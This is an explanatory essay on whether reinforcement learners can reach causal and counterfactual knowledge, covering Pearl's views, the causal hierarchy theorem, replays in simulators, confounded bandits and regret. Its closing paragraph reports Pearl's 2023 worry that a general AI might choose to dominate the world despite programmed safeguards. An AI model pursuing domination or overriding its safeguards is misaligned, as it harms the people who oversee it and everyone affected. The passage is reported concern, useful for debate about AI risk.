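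Even a perfect predictive model may leave causal questions unanswered. Suppose that pressing a button makes a lamp light up and a bell ring at the next step. A model can give the exact probability of both without showing whether the lamp sets off the bell or the bell sets off the lamp. An agent that can only press the button does not need to know, but an electrician about to cut the wire to the lamp does. According to Richens and colleagues, almost all transition probabilities are compatible with either causal direction between any two variables that change in the same step. They conclude that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one.

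### Whether the causal model has to be built in

Neither theorem requires a programmer to supply the model. The LessWrong post about Pearl's 2023 interview goes further and argues against him directly. It points out that adding variables can turn a causal model into a larger, ordinary probabilistic model. A powerful enough learner could therefore learn causality without special machinery, as long as its data contain causal information. That information could come from records of other people's decisions and their results, from the learner's own actions, or from text.

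We can rewrite P(y|do(x)) as an ordinary conditional probability, for instance by adding a variable that records whether someone set X deliberately and conditioning on the cases where someone did. But the learner still needs data on those cases, or assumptions that replace that data. So causal knowledge doesn't need a format of its own, but it still has to come from somewhere other than passive observation, as Pearl requires.

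MuZero is the best example of an agent that learns its model instead of having one built in. Schrittwieser and colleagues, explaining their algorithm rather than answering Pearl, write that the agent "can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

In *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect*, a 2022 podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll, Pearl argued for starting from inherited knowledge. He compared learning everything from data to building an Einstein from an amoeba. He accepted that all knowledge originally came from the senses, but doubted that anyone could repeat billions of years of evolution or reproduce the accidents, such as meteor strikes, that shaped it. People already know that a rooster's crow does not make the sun rise, he said, so machines should use that knowledge. Even after discovering a causal diagram, he added, a machine would still have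 to learn how to use it, and the diagram should resemble the ones in people's heads if people are to understand and trust the machine. MuZero's hidden states, which need not match anything on the board, would not meet that last condition.

Pearl sees a role for learning by trial. He told Carroll that babies experiment in the crib to build a causal diagram of their small world. But he said they are born with a craving to find out how things work, whether or not it brings a reward, while other animals act for rewards. On that view, an agent that stops exploring once it has found what brings rewards would never complete its diagram.

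Pearl grants that experience can produce causal knowledge in principle, so the disagreement is largely about how much experience that takes. MuZero learned without being given the rules, but in games that a computer can easily play millions of times. Experienced Minecraft players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. An earlier version of Dreamer found diamonds without human examples, but its training ran to 100 million steps, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

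Dreamer 4 avoided that by learning from footage of people who already knew how to play. Its designers also used their own causal knowledge. They trained its predictions only on footage they had not selected for success, because selected footage would have made the predictions too optimistic, and they kept information about the player's current task from influencing those predictions. Dreamer 4 therefore started from inherited knowledge, in the form of examples and design choices rather than a causal diagram.

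## Whether a reinforcement learner can know what would have happened

An agent can know exactly how often each of its actions succeeds and still not know whether a different action would have succeeded on a particular occasion. This is why Pearl wrote in his 2021 thread that physical interventions do not take a learner to the third rung. Bareinboim (2020), in *Towards Causal Reinforcement Learning (CRL)*, likewise concludes that an agent cannot infer from its interventions alone what would have happened if it had acted differently.

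### Two machines that no experiment can tell apart

Two imaginary gambling machines each have a lever that the player can pull left or right. Before every play, the machine flips a fair coin out of sight. The first machine pays whenever the coin lands heads, whichever way the player pulls. In the second machine, the coin determines which pull pays.

| Hidden coin | First machine, left | First machine, right | Second machine, left | Second machine, right |
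|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | wins | wins | wins | loses |
| Tails | loses | loses | loses | wins |

Each column contains one win and one loss, so both directions win half the time on both machines. An agent could play a million times under any policy, and the results would look the same on either machine. But suppose it has just pulled left and won. The coin must have landed heads, so pulling right would have won on the first machine and lost on the second. The agent can't detect this difference because it sees only one cell of the table on each play, and the machines differ in which results appear in the same row.

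An agent that only maximizes reward has no reason to find this out, because no policy can win more than half the time on either machine. The difference matters when someone asks who or what is to blame. Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard use the same structure to describe a patient who took a treatment and died. Trials show that the treatment makes no difference on average, but that doesn't determine whether this patient would have died anyway or survived without it.

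Experiments usually narrow the answer more than they do here. If pulling left won 90 per cent of the time and pulling right 80 per cent, both choices would win on the same play between 70 and 80 per cent of the time. After a win on the left, the probability that the right would also have won would be between 78 and 89 per cent. Further experiments of the same kind would not narrow that range.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

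Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that the two machines are typical. Rung three "collapses" to rung two if every structural causal model that matches the true one in all observations and experiments also matches it in all counterfactuals. A rung almost never collapses to a lower one, in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero chance of a collapse.

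The proof for rung three starts with the true model and two settings of the background factors that lead to different responses to the same intervention. It swaps these responses in a small share of cases, which changes the counterfactuals but not the experimental averages. Similarly, we can turn the first gambling machine into the second by swapping the results for heads and tails in the "right" column.

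Exceptions can exist even though their probability is zero, just as a dartboard contains exact points that a dart has zero probability of hitting. The paper that proves the theorem gives the example of a variable that always copies another, as when a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on. Anyone who has tested the switch knows that the lamp would have been off if the switch had been off. Such models are a vanishing share of all possible models, but engineers build them on purpose, and the rules of Go are also deterministic. Reinforcement learners often train in games and computer programs, so they meet the exceptions far more often than they would if models were drawn at random.

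The theorem shows only that lower-rung data leave at least one counterfactual question open, so a learner may still be able to answer others. It also doesn't cover data combined with assumptions. Pearl has worked on what such combinations can achieve. In *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) characterise the counterfactuals whose probabilities can be inferred from physical experiments. Inferring the probability that an action is both necessary and sufficient for an outcome requires a further assumption. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives the example of the probability that physical activity causes diabetes in this sense, which no trial can measure but which a researcher may have good grounds to set to zero. The headache example used the same kind of assumption, that aspirin never makes a headache last longer. Pearl's claim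 about interventions is therefore right for a learner that has no other information.

### Replaying the same moment

If the gambling machine is a computer program, the agent can easily find out what would have happened. It saves the program's state, including the seed that determines its random numbers, and pulls left. It then restores the saved state and pulls right. The hidden coin lands the same way both times, so the agent sees a whole row of the table. In Go, a program can likewise return to an earlier position and try another move. This shows how the game would have gone if the opponent is another program restored to the same saved state, but not if the opponent is Lee Sedol, because he would remember the first attempt.

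Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, rule out replays by assuming that a unit, such as a patient or one round on a slot machine, can go through each causal process only once. Even if an antidote reversed the effect of a drug, the patient might have developed a tolerance in the meantime, so a second trial would in effect test a different patient. The assumption is sensible for the physical world, but it does not hold for a simulator with a saved seed.

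A replay also shows only what would have happened in the simulator. An agent with a learned world model might correctly predict that both directions win half the time, and use its own random numbers to generate imaginary plays. Restoring the seed would give a definite answer about the other direction, but that answer would depend on how the model happened to use those numbers, and no amount of real play could correct it. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates what experiments can test in a model from its counterfactual assumptions, which the analyst has to choose because no data can refute them.

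### Counterfactuals that experiments can measure

Raghavan and Bareinboim show that experimenters can collect some rung-three data without replays, which researchers had generally presumed impossible. To check whether an experiment can measure a counterfactual quantity, they list every variable needed to produce it and the conditions under which each is needed. If the same variable appears under two different conditions, no experiment can measure the quantity. Otherwise, an experimenter with fine enough control can. For example, no experiment can measure the results of both pulling left and pulling right on the same play, because the play would need to have two results.

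Raghavan and Bareinboim give an example of a counterfactual quantity that an experiment can measure. A college screens applications with two programs, one for admission and one for financial aid. It can give the two programs the same CV under names that suggest different races, and count how often an applicant would be admitted under one name and refused aid under the other. This combines two hypothetical worlds, but each program runs only once per applicant. In simulations, Raghavan and Bareinboim trained 1,000 pairs of screening programs to satisfy fairness measures from ordinary experiments, and nearly half still discriminated by more than the 5 per cent threshold. Programs trained on the counterfactual measure nearly always met the threshold.

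*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates the requirement that the experiment must capture how the counterfactuals depend on each other within the same unit. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) examine which further counterfactuals one can calculate from such measurements.

### Asking before and after the result is known

Schulte and Poupart distinguish two kinds of questions an agent can ask about its own choice. One is a "what-if" question, such as "What if I had taken a shot instead of passing?" The other is a "hindsight" question, which adds that the pass failed to produce a goal. They find that an online learner can answer the what-if question from its ordinary averages but needs a causal model to answer the hindsight question.

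A learner that knows everything that influenced its choice learns nothing new from having made it. The healthy hockey player in the earlier example scores on half of all shots, so after passing, the player can say that a shot would have had a 50 per cent chance of scoring. But the result of the pass gives the player new information, because it may depend on things the player could not see.

Suppose the goalkeeper is unfit half the time, and a healthy player's shot always scores against an unfit goalkeeper but never against a fit one. Passes lead to a goal 35 per cent of the time. If passes work 70 per cent of the time against an unfit goalkeeper and never against a fit one, a failed pass suggests that the goalkeeper was fit, and the chance that a shot would have scored drops from 50 to 23 per cent. If the goalkeeper's fitness makes no difference to passes, the chance stays at 50 per cent.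 The player's record of shots and passes would look the same in both cases.

Pearl puts both kinds of question on rung three, but he considers the what-if question simpler. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, the last chapter of *The Book of Why*, he and Mackenzie call it "a very important target for machine learning". A machine that can answer it can treat its own intention as evidence and work out what would happen if it acted otherwise. Their example is a former smoker who feels tempted by a cigarette and should think about the reasons for the temptation before acting on it.

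### What an inclination can reveal

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, invented a casino where gamblers could use such evidence to win more money. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines blink half the time. Without realising it, sober gamblers choose machine 1 when the machines aren't blinking and machine 2 when they are, while drunk gamblers do the opposite. The casino knows this and sets the chances of winning accordingly. Asterisks mark the machine that gamblers naturally choose.

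| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

Gamblers choosing between two machines win 15 per cent of the time if they follow their inclination and 45 per cent if they always do the opposite. The law requires a rate of 30 per cent, so inspectors send players to machines at random, and find that both machines pay exactly 30 per cent. Standard learning algorithms compare the same two averages and do no better than a coin toss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that their losses relative to the best strategy grow in proportion to the number of plays.

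To find this out, the learner has to interrupt a gambler who is about to play, record which machine the gambler intended to use, and then choose a machine at random. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl built this into Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each action with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. Their version keeps a separate estimate for each combination of intention and action, and in their simulations it learned to beat the casino's 30 per cent.

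This seems to conflict with Schulte and Poupart, who say that an online learner's ordinary averages are enough. But Schulte and Poupart assume that an agent knows the causes of its own actions, whereas the gamblers do not know what draws them to a machine. A gambler who noted their own drunkenness and the blinking lights could choose the better machine in every column and would also win 45 per cent of the time, so in this casino the inclination is as useful as those observations.

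The casino is a better model of a program that advises people than of one that chooses its own actions. The aspirin app could ask users what they were about to do. In the earlier figures, aspirin raises the chance of recovery from 32 to 58 per cent for people who were about to take it, but only from 68 to 82 per cent for the others. The app would learn something about severity from users' answers without measuring it. The 2026 introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues recommends decisions of this kind for agents that have their own biases and face an adversary, and also considers how to balance better results against the agent's autonomy.

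Raghavan and Bareinboim take the idea further with a simulated social media user who wants to stay within a daily time limit. Each evening she uses either her phone or her computer, and the platform exploits her habits. She keeps to the limit on 65 per cent of days if she follows her inclination and on 70 per cent if she chooses at random. Taking her inclination into account raises this to 75 per cent. She reaches 80 per cent if, before deciding, she also logs in on a random device to see which advertisements appear. A standard method that treated the inclination and the advertisements only as extra context did much worse. All the counterfactual information comes from before the final outcome, so even the best strategy does not show what would have happened, given that outcome, had she used the other device.

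### Learners trained on counterfactuals

Other researchers have trained agents to use hindsight, with help from a model or a simulator. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing and colleagues (2018) used a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which the agent sees only part of the board. Their method takes a recorded game, infers what the hidden part probably looked like, and works out how a different policy would have done in the same game. It learned better policies than a method that generated new games from the model alone. But the researchers supplied the rules of the puzzle, so the agent did not have to learn from its own trials how the hidden factors worked.

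*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta et al., 2019) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a neural network on many small causal systems, each with different connections, without giving it an explicit causal model. In the counterfactual version, the final question reused the random influences from the previous trial, so the agent could get more reward by inferring them, and it learned to do so. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training repeatedly rewarded the agent for right answers about the same random influences under a new intervention, and ordinary experiments do not provide such answers.

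In *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) applied the approach to a simulated three-fingered robot that arranges blocks. They first trained a network to predict how the blocks would move after a change to their mass and the goal shape, and compared its predictions with what happened in the simulator. The network had to summarise hidden causal factors in a list of numbers, which the researchers then added to the robot's observations before training it by reinforcement learning. They tested the robot in twelve settings, with 200 attempts in each, varying conditions such as the blocks' mass and size and the floor's friction. They report that counterfactual training made the robot learn better and cope better with changed conditions. Here too, the simulator provided the correct answers, which a real robot could not obtain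 by acting.

### Regret, responsibility and moral machines

Pearl wants machines to reach the third rung because people use it to correct one another. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, he and Mackenzie imagine a household robot that starts vacuuming while its owner is asleep. The owner tells it, "You shouldn't have woken me up." The robot should understand that the noise was the problem, and that the complaint also applies to vacuuming downstairs. But it should still vacuum when the owner is awake or out, or if the vacuum cleaner has a silencer. A reinforcement learner that received the complaint only as a low reward might need many more trials to learn which of these details mattered.

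Pearl and Mackenzie make a similar point about a football coach who tells a player, "You should have passed the ball to Charlie." The coach cannot list every situation where the advice applies and does not know exactly what led to the player's decision. The player has to identify the reasons and give them a different weight next time. They think a machine would need a causal model of the world, a rough causal model of its own software, and a memory of how its intentions turned out to do the same.

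Pearl uses "regret" for the comparison between what happened and what would have happened after a different action. In reinforcement learning, the word usually means the reward a learner has lost, on average, by not following the best policy. Regret in this second sense is always zero on the two gambling machines, because every policy wins half the time. But if an agent pulls left and loses on the first machine, it has nothing to regret in Pearl's sense, because pulling right would also have lost. On the second machine, pulling right would have won. An agent can therefore minimise the usual kind of regret without being able to work out Pearl's kind.

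In 2018, Pearl and Mackenzie thought people would be able to build machines that distinguish good from evil at least as reliably as humans do. They rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which lead to contradictions. A moral machine would first need to reflect on its own actions, and they expected empathy and fairness to follow, because these require the same kind of reasoning with another agent included. The step from self-reflection to empathy and fairness is the weakest part of their argument, because a machine can know it woke its owner without caring, and a swindler also has to work out how other people would have reacted.

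By 2023 Pearl was much less confident. When Mackenzie asked whether regret could still equip a machine to make ethical judgements, he said that regret and responsibility would be part of general AI, and that programmers would implement them with counterfactual logic. But he said the machine might decide to dominate the world however well people programmed such safeguards, and he recalled that Homo sapiens had extinguished the other human species. He had earlier told Mackenzie that general AI would eventually become smarter than scientists by modifying its theories and testing the results. He now suggested that it could try world domination as one of these modifications, and might "decide it's fun, and pursue it with vigor". He used to compare AI to teenagers, who think faster than their parents but usually turn out well if properly educated. He no longer found this reassuring, because the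 machines he had in mind would be a hundred million times faster.
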